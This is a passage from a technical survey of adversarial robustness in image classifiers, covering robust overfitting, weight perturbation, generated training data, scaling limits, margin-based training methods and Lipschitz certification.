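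Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a much worse case. Their inputs have d − 1 large values, each +1 or −1, and one tiny value whose sign is the label. A linear classifier that uses the tiny value is always right, but a tiny perturbation wipes that value out. The large values also determine the label, but through a rule with no pattern, so the learner has to see nearly every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each extra value, so a robust classifier exists, but finding it takes exponentially many examples. Natural images surely have more structure than this. Still, Prach and Lampert found on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets that more training data reliably improved robustness, and they regard the amount of data as the main factor.

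### Robust overfitting

Ordinary deep networks usually keep improving on test data as long as training continues, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks don't. On CIFAR-10, test error under PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after the training schedule first cut the step size at epoch 100 (the 100th pass through the training data). It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images was still falling. On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, the lowest error was 62.7%, but the average over the last five epochs was 85.5%.

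The simplest remedy is to stop early, keeping the weights from the epoch that does best on held-out images. Early stopping also explains most of the advantage of TRADES. Its reported error under PGD was 43.4%, and the plain min-max method stopped at its best epoch reached 43.2%. When Rice and colleagues trained a TRADES network to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. The earlier comparison was between a TRADES network stopped near its best epoch and a plain min-max network trained well past its own. These figures slightly understate the error of both methods, because the best epoch was chosen using the test set. Later measurements with AutoAttack also show a small difference, with robust accuracy of 52.60% for the plain method and 53.08% for TRADES on the same architecture.

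Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, blanking out parts of images and blending pairs of images, all standard remedies for overfitting, but none clearly beat early stopping. Changing the size of the network didn't remove the problem either. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that, under certain conditions on the data, there are infinitely many large networks that fit the attacked training images almost perfectly and still do well on new ones. Robust overfitting is therefore avoidable in principle, but their proof doesn't provide a way to train such a network, and they also find that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable.

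### Flatness in the weights

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) connects the gap between training and test accuracy under attack to how sharply the loss rises when the network's weights change. The paper measures this by moving all the weights some distance in a random direction, attacking the altered network afresh, and recording the average loss. If the loss barely changes, it is flat around those weights. Early in training, the loss was flat and the gap was small. After the best epoch, the loss around the weights became sharper and the gap widened. By epoch 200, accuracy under attack was 84% on training images but only 43% on test images.

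Smoothness in the input means that the loss changes little when the pixels change, whereas flatness in the weights means that it changes little when the weights change. An attacker in this threat model can change only the pixels. For a linear score w·x, changing the input by δ moves the score by w·δ, which depends on the size of the weights, while changing the weights by v moves it by v·x, which depends on the size of the input. Adversarial training already limits the loss under pixel changes on the training images. Flatness still matters because, if small changes to the weights ruin the network's robustness, that robustness probably depends on details of the particular training sample.

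Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, makes the network flatter by adding a second attack to each training step. After perturbing the images, it perturbs the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch. It computes the training gradient at these worse weights, then removes the perturbation and applies the update:

$$\min_\theta \max_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v, x+\delta, y)\Big], \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\|\theta_l\| \text{ for each layer } l.$$

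The limit on v is relative to the size of each layer's weights. An absolute limit would make little sense, because in many networks one can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output. The typical value of γ was 0.005, or half a percent.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds about 8% to training time. On CIFAR-10, it raised a small network's accuracy under PGD at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%, so most of the overfitting disappeared. The gain over an early-stopped network was smaller, from 52.79% to 55.39% with a slightly weaker weight perturbation. AWP also raised the accuracy of a larger network trained with TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17% under AutoAttack.

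Early stopping gave the flattest region of the methods compared, but not the highest test robustness, because the network hadn't yet learned to resist attacks on the training images. A large γ causes the same problem. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise finds that large weight perturbations reduce robustness, and attributes AWP's benefit mainly to its suppression of overfitting. Flatness therefore seems to help robustness learned on the training images carry over to test images, which is useful only if the network has learned enough.

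### More images, real and generated

If a lack of data limits robustness, researchers can add more images, which don't need human labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into an accuracy part, which needs labels, and a stability part, which doesn't because it only measures whether predictions change under perturbation. The second term of TRADES doesn't need labels either, for the same reason. In practice, researchers usually label the extra images with an ordinary classifier and then train on everything. With these extra images, TRADES training reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, over six points more than without them.

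Suitable extra photographs aren't always available, so researchers turned to diffusion models, which generate images by starting with noise and removing it step by step. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They mixed about seven generated images with every three real ones and trained with TRADES for 400 epochs. Each epoch still covered 50,000 images, so adding generated images didn't lengthen training.

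| Generated images available | Accuracy under AutoAttack, best epoch | Accuracy under AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Training on half a million generated images eliminated robust overfitting, and early stopping no longer mattered. Beyond that number, more images helped this network little unless it also trained longer. With 50 million images, 1,600 epochs and larger batches, it reached 67.17% robust accuracy. A much bigger network, trained for 2,000 epochs, reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy.

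It's a little odd that this works, because the generator was trained only on the training set, so in a strict sense its images contain no new information about the world. Presumably the generator's design captures regularities of images that the classifier's own training does not, and the classifier learns these from the samples. Image quality also matters. Wang and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better ones. Training with a million images made in five denoising steps (FID 35.5) gave 57.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a million made in twenty steps (FID 1.8) gave 63.35%. Adding standard ways of varying the training images, such as cutting patches out of them, gave no further improvement.

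The internal representations of diffusion models, as well as their samples, may be useful for training robust classifiers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains across datasets and training settings from training classifiers to match these representations.

### Width, depth and block design

A robust classifier has a harder function to learn because it has to give the right answer throughout a small region around each image. Its decision boundary has to bend around whole regions instead of passing between points. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks couldn't learn such a function. Under PGD training, these networks predicted the same class for every digit, although ordinary training of the same networks worked well. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks got larger.

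A network's robustness also depends on how its capacity is arranged. *Robust Principles* (2023) tests rules for a network's depth and width and for the design of its repeated blocks, including the use of smooth activation functions. Across networks of 26 to 267 million weights, the rules added 1 to 3 points of AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and 4 to 9 points on ImageNet. ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet network, went from 39.78% to 46.26%, a large gain for a change of architecture alone. The gain was smaller near the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking, where the redesigned network improved on the 70.69% of Wang and colleagues by only 0.38 points.

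### Scaling laws and the limit near 90%

Since bigger networks, more images and better images all help, it's natural to wonder how far they could go together. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. For perfect images, two of these reduce to

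$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is what remains however large they get. With lower image quality, the remaining loss is higher.

The formulas implied that, with good images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record network was too big for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, with the same amount of computation, and it reached 71.59%. With more computation and 500 million training samples, their best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

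The long-run forecast is much less encouraging. Even with perfect images and unlimited computation, the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The forecast extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times more computation than their largest run, so the exact figures are not very reliable. It also assumes current training methods and one family of architectures. But accuracy improved slowly even within the range they tested, which suggests that scale alone won't close the gap.

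Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether the missing 10% was due to the networks. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the attacked versions of those images. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the full set is 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

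Some of the human errors were unrelated to the attack, because the raters also misread some of the clean versions. To isolate the images that the attack had spoiled, the team counted an image as valid if at least two of its four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like a different class, such as a bird instead of a horse, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed nothing clear. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

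This undermines the assumption that perturbations within a budget of 8/255 are too small to change the true label. On 32 × 32 photographs they sometimes do change it, at least when the attack targets a robust network, which the attacker may be able to fool only by changing what the image shows. A network that gave every attacked image its original label would then misclassify some of them. The study is small, and its raters were mostly its own authors, so the 7.3% is a rough estimate. The match between the human score and the fitted ceiling could also be partly luck.

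Robust networks share some errors with people, but this does not mean that they see as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and had 60 people choose between the two answers. On images designed around a particular classifier, that classifier matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance, while the majority view of other people matched those choices about 86% of the time. Images built to expose a classifier's mistakes are a harsh test of it, but 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images also agreed with people just 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

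### The best results so far

The table follows CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with all accuracies under attack measured by AutoAttack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Min-max training with early stopping, 2020 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation, 2020 | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
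| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Top RobustBench entry, July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The networks differ in size, so the rows don't isolate the effect of each method. But the largest gain in robust accuracy came with generated images and the longer training and bigger networks that they made worthwhile. Changes to the objective contributed much less. Clean accuracy also rose, which was perhaps unexpected given the TRADES experiments. With enough data, a network can improve in both clean and robust accuracy, although its clean accuracy remains below the 99.5% that Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

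The top entry, which Bunzel also identifies, has the same architecture as the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues but adds MeanSparse, a method that stabilises internal features. The ranking's entries for this budget date from 2018 to 2024, so a better network may exist that nobody has submitted.

On ImageNet, at the usual 4/255, the networks are often transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another. For one of the strongest of these, Swin-L, which has 197 million weights, Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.7% on clean images. Both figures come from a random sample of 1,000 images, so the robust accuracy has a margin of error of about three points.

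## Margin as distance from the decision boundary

Adversarial training fixes a perturbation budget ε and lowers the worst loss within it. Other defences try to push the decision boundary, where the correct class's logit ties with the largest other logit, away from the training inputs. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that lie more than ε from the boundary.

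Researchers usually call this distance the margin, but they also use the word for two other quantities, and confusing the three leads to false claims about robustness.

### Three quantities called margin

Take a classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a single score s(x) whose sign gives the prediction.

- The score margin, the correct logit's lead over its nearest rival, is simply y·s(x) here.
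- The input margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a correct prediction. It depends on the norm.
- The normalised margin belongs to the network and its training set. It is the smallest score margin on any training example, divided by a power of the length of θ, the list of all the weights:

$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i\, s(x_i)}{\|\theta\|^{L}}.$$

Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the score by c^L, where L is 1 for a linear classifier and 2 for a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The division therefore cancels any gain from scaling.

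Two linear classifiers that take a single number as input show how much these can differ. Both correctly classify x = 1, which has the label y = +1.

| | s(x) = x | s(x) = 1000x − 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision boundary | 0 | 0.99 |
| Score margin at x = 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Input margin at x = 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Normalised margin | 1 | 0.007 |

The second classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99.995%, against 73% for the first, yet a perturbation a hundred times smaller changes its prediction. A score margin guarantees a minimum distance to the decision boundary only when combined with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the score can change.

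In this linear example, the normalised margin closely follows the input margin. Much of the hope that ordinary training produces robust networks comes from assuming that deep networks behave the same way.

### Why maximising a margin need not give robustness

The hopeful argument has four premises:

1. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training drives its normalised margin towards a maximum.
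2. A network with a maximal normalised margin has large input margins on its training examples.
3. Those input margins carry over to new inputs.
4. Training gets there in a practical number of steps.

Ordinary training doesn't produce robust networks, so the four cannot all hold. Robust overfitting casts doubt on the transfer from training examples to new inputs, but the problems begin at an earlier step.

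Lyu and Li proved a theorem in 2019 that supports the claim about the normalised margin, and Ji and Telgarsky extended it in 2020. It covers ReLU networks whose score scales with the weights as above, trained with a logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After the network fits the training data, its weights grow without bound, and their direction approaches a KKT point of the problem of maximising the normalised margin. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, but it may not even be a local optimum.

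The argument fails at the step from normalised margin to input margin. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks under ℓ2 perturbations. Each training input has d values of typical size 1, so its length is √d, and any two inputs are nearly at right angles.

A robust network can be built by hand with one unit per training example. Each unit outputs 1 on its own example and 0 on all the others. Changing the network's prediction on any training example takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d. No network could improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the examples are only about √d apart.

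Gradient flow ends up somewhere else. Vardi and colleagues prove that, for m training examples with a reasonable balance of labels, one perturbation defeats every KKT point on every training example:

$$z = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i, \qquad \|z\| \le C\sqrt{d/m}.$$

Here η is a small positive number and C is a constant. The attacker subtracts z from a positive example or adds it to a negative one. The perturbation z is the sum of m steps, one along each training example, each about 1/m of that example's length. Because the steps are nearly at right angles to each other, their combined length is only about 1/√m of an example's length, but they still move a positive example's score from at least +1 to at most −1. With 1,024 orthogonal examples of 3,072 values each, the hand-built network withstands perturbations of about a quarter of an input's length, while the trained network fails at about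 1/32 of that length, times a constant that the theorem does not specify.

The fragile network has a larger normalised margin because it needs less weight. One unit can serve many examples by adding up their directions, which takes far smaller weights in total than using a separate unit for each example. The theorem covers every KKT point, so finding a better one wouldn't help.

The proof requires either fewer training examples than input dimensions or few examples exactly at the smallest score margin. In experiments, though, the same perturbation changed nearly all predictions even with far more examples than input dimensions, and widening the network made no difference. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it works against any two-layer network that gradient flow might produce from that data. This may partly explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

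Measurements on deeper networks support the same conclusion. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) estimated input margins throughout training on two sets of small greyscale images and on CIFAR-10. The average margin jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even while test error was still falling. Adversarial training of the same architectures kept the average margin much higher, which suggests that the networks had the capacity for larger margins. The estimates are upper bounds because they come from an attack, but they are unlikely to show the trend in the wrong direction.

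### Conditions under which training finds a robust network

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) shows that changing the type of unit in a network can change its robustness. The data form K tight clusters whose centres have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each cluster belongs to either the positive or the negative class. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network tends to learn only the average direction of each class, which is enough for clean accuracy but fails under ℓ2 perturbations of about 1/√K. If each unit learned a single cluster centre, the network could withstand perturbations of nearly √2/2, or 0.71. That is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier could withstand larger perturbations at both.

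Suppose K = 100, with 50 clusters in each class, and the input is a positive centre, so its component along that centre is 1 and its other components are 0. The attacker lowers all 50 positive components by 0.01 and raises all 50 negative ones by 0.01, a perturbation of length 0.1. The averaging network sums the components for each class and gets 0.5 for both, a tie. A network that cubes each component before summing gets about 0.97 for the positive class and 0.00005 for the negative class, because cubing makes the many small contributions negligible.

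Min and Vidal therefore replace the ReLU with a polynomial version that raises its output to a power p and divides by the length of the unit's weight vector to the power p − 1. This shrinks a unit's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights, which encourages each unit to line up with one cluster. They prove the two radii for idealised networks, and they conjecture that training finds these networks, with support from experiments and partial analysis. The conjecture assumes tight clusters, plenty of data, a wide network, small initial weights, long training, and a p of at least 3 but not too large.

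According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust solutions of this kind on clustered data. But gradient flow does not account for the number of steps, which can matter a lot. Smorodinsky and colleagues show this for a network with two ReLU units and two training examples, at −1 and +1. The best boundary is at 0, with an input margin of 1. Gradient descent converges to it, but for almost every starting point that already classifies both examples correctly, the margin after t steps is still short of 1 by an amount proportional to 1/ln t. Halving the shortfall means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million.

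The boundary converges slowly because its formula is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant set by the initial weights, while its denominator grows only like ln t. Under a standard random initialisation, the numerator's size settles at 1 or more in about 10% of the runs that train successfully. Getting within 0.01 of the best margin would then take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. If the biases start at zero, the boundary begins in the ideal place, but training moves it away before it slowly returns. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, but they haven't proved this. A modest shortfall in the margin would matter much less in practice than the failure that Vardi and colleagues found, in which training moves towards the wrong network.

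### The linearised margin loss

If ordinary training doesn't enlarge input margins, a defence can put them in the loss. Because their exact size is too hard to compute for a deep network, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimate it by pretending that the logits are linear around the input. The distance at which class i ties with the correct class y is then

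$$\tilde d_i(x) = \frac{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_i(x)\|_q}.$$

The numerator is a gap between logits, and the denominator is how steeply that gap changes with the input. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute slopes, and for ℓ2 it is their Euclidean length. The formula is exact for a linear classifier. The training loss for each wrong class is max(0, γ − d̃ᵢ), which is zero once the estimated distance reaches a target γ. A misclassified input has a negative distance, so its loss is larger. Elsayed and colleagues also apply the loss to distances measured at hidden layers.

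Differentiating the denominator with respect to the weights would require second derivatives, which are slow to compute, so the method treats the denominator as a constant when updating the weights. Each update then targets the logit gap without accounting for changes in the slope. In the one-dimensional example above, this could move the first classifier towards the second.

The original tests used only FGSM and an iterated version of it. On ImageNet, the margin loss raised accuracy under FGSM from 33% to 44% at ε = 0.1. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) later tested the input-layer version of the loss on a small CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. The network's accuracy was 14.29% under Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss and 0% under AutoAttack.

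### Max-Margin Adversarial training

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, search for the boundary instead of extrapolating to it. Their objective for Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \max\big(0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i)\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} L(\theta, x_j, y_j),$$

where d_θ(x) is the input margin. The first term is a hinge: it pushes each margin up until it reaches d_max and then leaves it alone. Misclassified inputs get the ordinary loss, since there is no point in enlarging the region around a wrong answer.

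The margin is itself the result of a search, so it isn't obvious how to differentiate it. Ding and colleagues show that it is enough to lower the loss at the nearest boundary point. The correct class ties with another there, so an update that favours the correct class puts that point on the right side, and the boundary has to retreat. In practice, each training step does the following:

1. Split the batch into correctly and incorrectly classified images.
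2. For each correct image, run PGD with a radius stored for that image.
3. Search along the resulting direction, by repeated halving, for the distance at which the prediction changes, and store this as the image's new radius.
4. If the distance is below d_max, train on the image at that distance.
5. Add the ordinary loss on clean images, which keeps the loss surface steep enough for PGD to work.

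Each image therefore has its own search radius, which changes as the network does. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same ε for every image, which can shrink margins that are already smaller than ε. Suppose the boundary is 3 brightness levels from an image and training attacks the image at 8. An update can lower the loss at 8 without correcting the prediction there, while moving the boundary from 3 levels away to 2.

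The experiments partly support this. CIFAR-10 networks trained at a fixed ε of 24/255 reached only about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. When Ding and colleagues raised ε gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs, the network trained normally and reached 58.36% clean accuracy. In a separate ℓ2 comparison on training images, 37.8% of margins were below 0.05 after adversarial training, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

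In its original evaluation, an MMA network kept 47.18% accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest test, which combined 320 PGD attacks, many of them transferred from other networks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports that AutoAttack reduced this to 41.44%, below the 44.04% of the 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss had left 50.12%, so some of the apparent robustness came from using the wrong loss in the attack. The original evaluation was sound for ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5, where accuracy fell only from 66.18% to 66.09%.

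### DyART and the movement of the boundary

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how the boundary moves during training. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to an input, m the score margin and θ̇ the rate at which training changes the weights. The input margin then grows at the rate

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, m(\hat x)\cdot\dot\theta}{\|\nabla_x\, m(\hat x)\|_q}.$$

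The numerator is how fast the update raises the score margin at the boundary point, and the denominator is how steeply the score margin changes with the input there. If an update raises the score margin by 0.1 where the slope is 10, the boundary moves 0.01 farther from the input.

In two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% accuracy under PGD, a single update of ordinary adversarial training moved the decision boundary closer to some images that were already vulnerable. Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, this happened to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the update was computed on the same batch. The measurement covers only single updates, and an image that loses margin in one may regain it in the next, so it doesn't show that these images end up worse off.

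Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, or DyART, is designed to reduce the conflict by prioritising small margins. An image with margin R adds a penalty of e^(−αR)/α if R is below a threshold, and no penalty above it. The penalty falls fastest at small R, so enlarging the smallest margins reduces it most. To save computation, DyART measures distance to a smoothed boundary that always lies slightly closer to the image than the real one. Unlike the linearised loss, DyART includes the slope at the boundary when computing the gradient of the margin. Among images with margins below 4/255 on the non-robust network, DyART cut the share whose margins were shrinking from 29.2% to 15.3%.

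It is unclear how much of this comes from giving priority to images near the boundary, because the priority is slight. With the published CIFAR-10 settings (α = 3 and a threshold of 16/255), an image on the boundary gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one at the threshold.

Xu and colleagues trained one architecture with several methods, tuned each for the 8/255 budget, and tested them with AutoAttack:

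| Method | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| MMA training | 83.22% | 74.24% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

At 8/255, DyART has a small advantage of 1.5 points over adversarial training and 0.4 points over TRADES. With extra generated images, it reached 63.89%, in the same range as TRADES with generated images.

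### Simple and complex methods compared

DyART is much more complicated than the linearised loss, so Brooks and colleagues added its components to the simpler method to see which mattered. The table gives the version of each with the best accuracy under Auto-PGD, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The burn-in is a period of ordinary training before the margin loss starts.

| Method | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
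|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With a search for the boundary | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With a search for the smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

A simple method has the highest robust accuracy under Auto-PGD alone, at 49.26%, but AutoAttack reduces it almost to zero. DyART loses only 0.28 points between the two attacks. The simple method's 49-point drop is a clear case of gradient masking, probably caused by large logits, since its loss increases logit gaps without regard to slope.

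Brooks and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the burn-in and the exponential cost are both valuable, because it rests on gains that disappear under AutoAttack. Their other conclusion is better supported. Measuring the distance more accurately did not help by itself, and they suspect that DyART's robustness comes from computing correctly how the margin changes with the weights. That robustness came with a drop of over 16 points in clean accuracy compared with an ordinary network of the same design, a much greater drop than in the larger networks that Xu and colleagues used.

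### Which margins decide robust accuracy

Xu and colleagues object that earlier methods, including MMA training, enlarge the average margin, although an attacker can exploit only the images with small margins. Hypothetical networks that each classify ten images correctly can help test this objection. Their margins are measured in brightness levels, and the attacker's budget is 8 levels.

| Network | Margins | Average | Smallest | Robust accuracy |
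|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five of 24, five of 2 | 13 | 2 | 50% |
| B | Ten of 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| C | Ten of 6 | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| D | Nine of 10, one of 1 | 9.1 | 1 | 90% |

Network A has a higher average margin than B but is less robust, so the objection is right about plain averages. But C's smallest margin is larger than D's, and C has no robustness at this budget. Robustness at a fixed ε depends on how many margins exceed ε, so raising a margin from 1 to 6 gains nothing if the attacker can move 8.

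The hinge in MMA training also makes its target better than a plain average, because it ignores any part of a margin above d_max. With a d_max of 16, network A's capped average is 9 and B's is 10, which is the right order. If misclassified images count as having zero margin, the average capped margin divided by d_max equals the robust accuracy averaged over all budgets from 0 to d_max. That is a reasonable target for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget, which is the case Ding and colleagues had in mind.

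MMA training's poor results are more likely due to how it moves the margins than to its target. If the target were at fault, MMA should do worse than adversarial training at some budgets and better at others, but in the AutoAttack comparison it does worse at all five. Xu and colleagues point out that its formula for the margin's gradient doesn't cover the ℓ∞ norm, and that in training it treats the formula's scale factor as a constant. The close agreement between attacks in ℓ2 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

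Giving priority to vulnerable images also fails if the method cannot identify them. Xu and colleagues tested two methods that give such images more weight in adversarial training. GAIRAT judges vulnerability by how many attack steps it takes to fool the network, and kept 38.16% accuracy at 8/255. MAIL judges it by score margin and kept 50.14%, even when combined with TRADES. Both did worse than adversarial training that weights all images equally.

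## Lipschitz bounds on sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the constant is small and has a known upper bound, the score margin from a single run of the network on an image gives a guaranteed minimum distance from that image to the decision boundary.

### From score margin to certificate

Let F(x) be the list of logits that a network gives for the input x. The network's Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is the smallest number L for which

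$$\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } \delta.$$

Suppose the network predicts the right class with a score margin of m. An attacker has to close the gap between that class's logit and another's. The least movement that does this lowers the first logit by m/2 and raises the second by m/2, which moves the list of logits a distance of m/√2. A perturbation δ moves it by at most L‖δ‖₂, so the prediction can't change unless L‖δ‖₂ is at least m/√2. The certified radius is therefore

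$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

A margin m of 0.6 with a Lipschitz constant L of 1 certifies a radius of about 0.424. A margin of 20 with L = 10,000 certifies a radius of about 0.0014, which is 300 times smaller. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies m and L by the same factor, so the inflated logits that defeat PGD do not change the certified radius. For ℓ∞ perturbations, with L also measured in that norm, the √2 in the radius formula m/(√2L) becomes 2.

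Brau and colleagues compare two networks around a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a score margin of 10.2, but lost all of it within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. In a network with L = 1, a margin of only 0.34 was enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

### Why the product bound is loose

The formula still works if L is an upper bound instead of the exact constant, although the certificate gets smaller. The simplest upper bound comes from the layers. A linear layer with weight matrix W magnifies a change by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest of its singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions. A ReLU doesn't magnify changes at all. A chain of K such layers therefore satisfies

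$$L \le \|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2 \cdots \|W_K\|_2.$$

Szegedy and colleagues computed these factors for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. The bounds for its eight weight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000. With that value, a margin of 20 would certify a radius of 0.000018, which is far smaller than the 0.0039 perturbation produced by changing one pixel value by one brightness level.

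The product bound assumes that each layer's output points in the direction the next layer stretches most. Take a layer that multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, followed by a layer that does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 100. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, can also make the bound loose. If the block's own bound is 1, the bound for the sum is 2, and fifty such blocks in sequence give a bound of about 10¹⁵. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist.

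One remedy is to bound the slope only near a given image. If L holds within a distance R of the image, the certified radius is the smaller of R and m/(√2 L). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews several ways to find such a local constant. Fast-Lip identifies which ReLUs could switch on or off within the region and bounds the gradient accordingly. Mixed-integer programming treats every ReLU as a switch and finds the exact constant, but only for small networks. CLEVER samples gradients around the image and extrapolates to estimate the largest. It scales well, but its estimate does not certify a radius. Local methods must also be rerun for every image, so researchers now mostly build networks whose product bound is already small and tight.

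### Keeping each layer's bound at 1

The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. All its singular values are 1, so a chain of orthogonal layers can't magnify a change. It also has no directions in which a change shrinks, which would loosen the product bound. Ordinary weight updates don't normally preserve orthogonality, so researchers enforce it through the loss, the formula for the weights, or the optimiser.

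**A penalty in the loss.** Parseval networks, which Cissé and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty for each weight matrix:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2.$$

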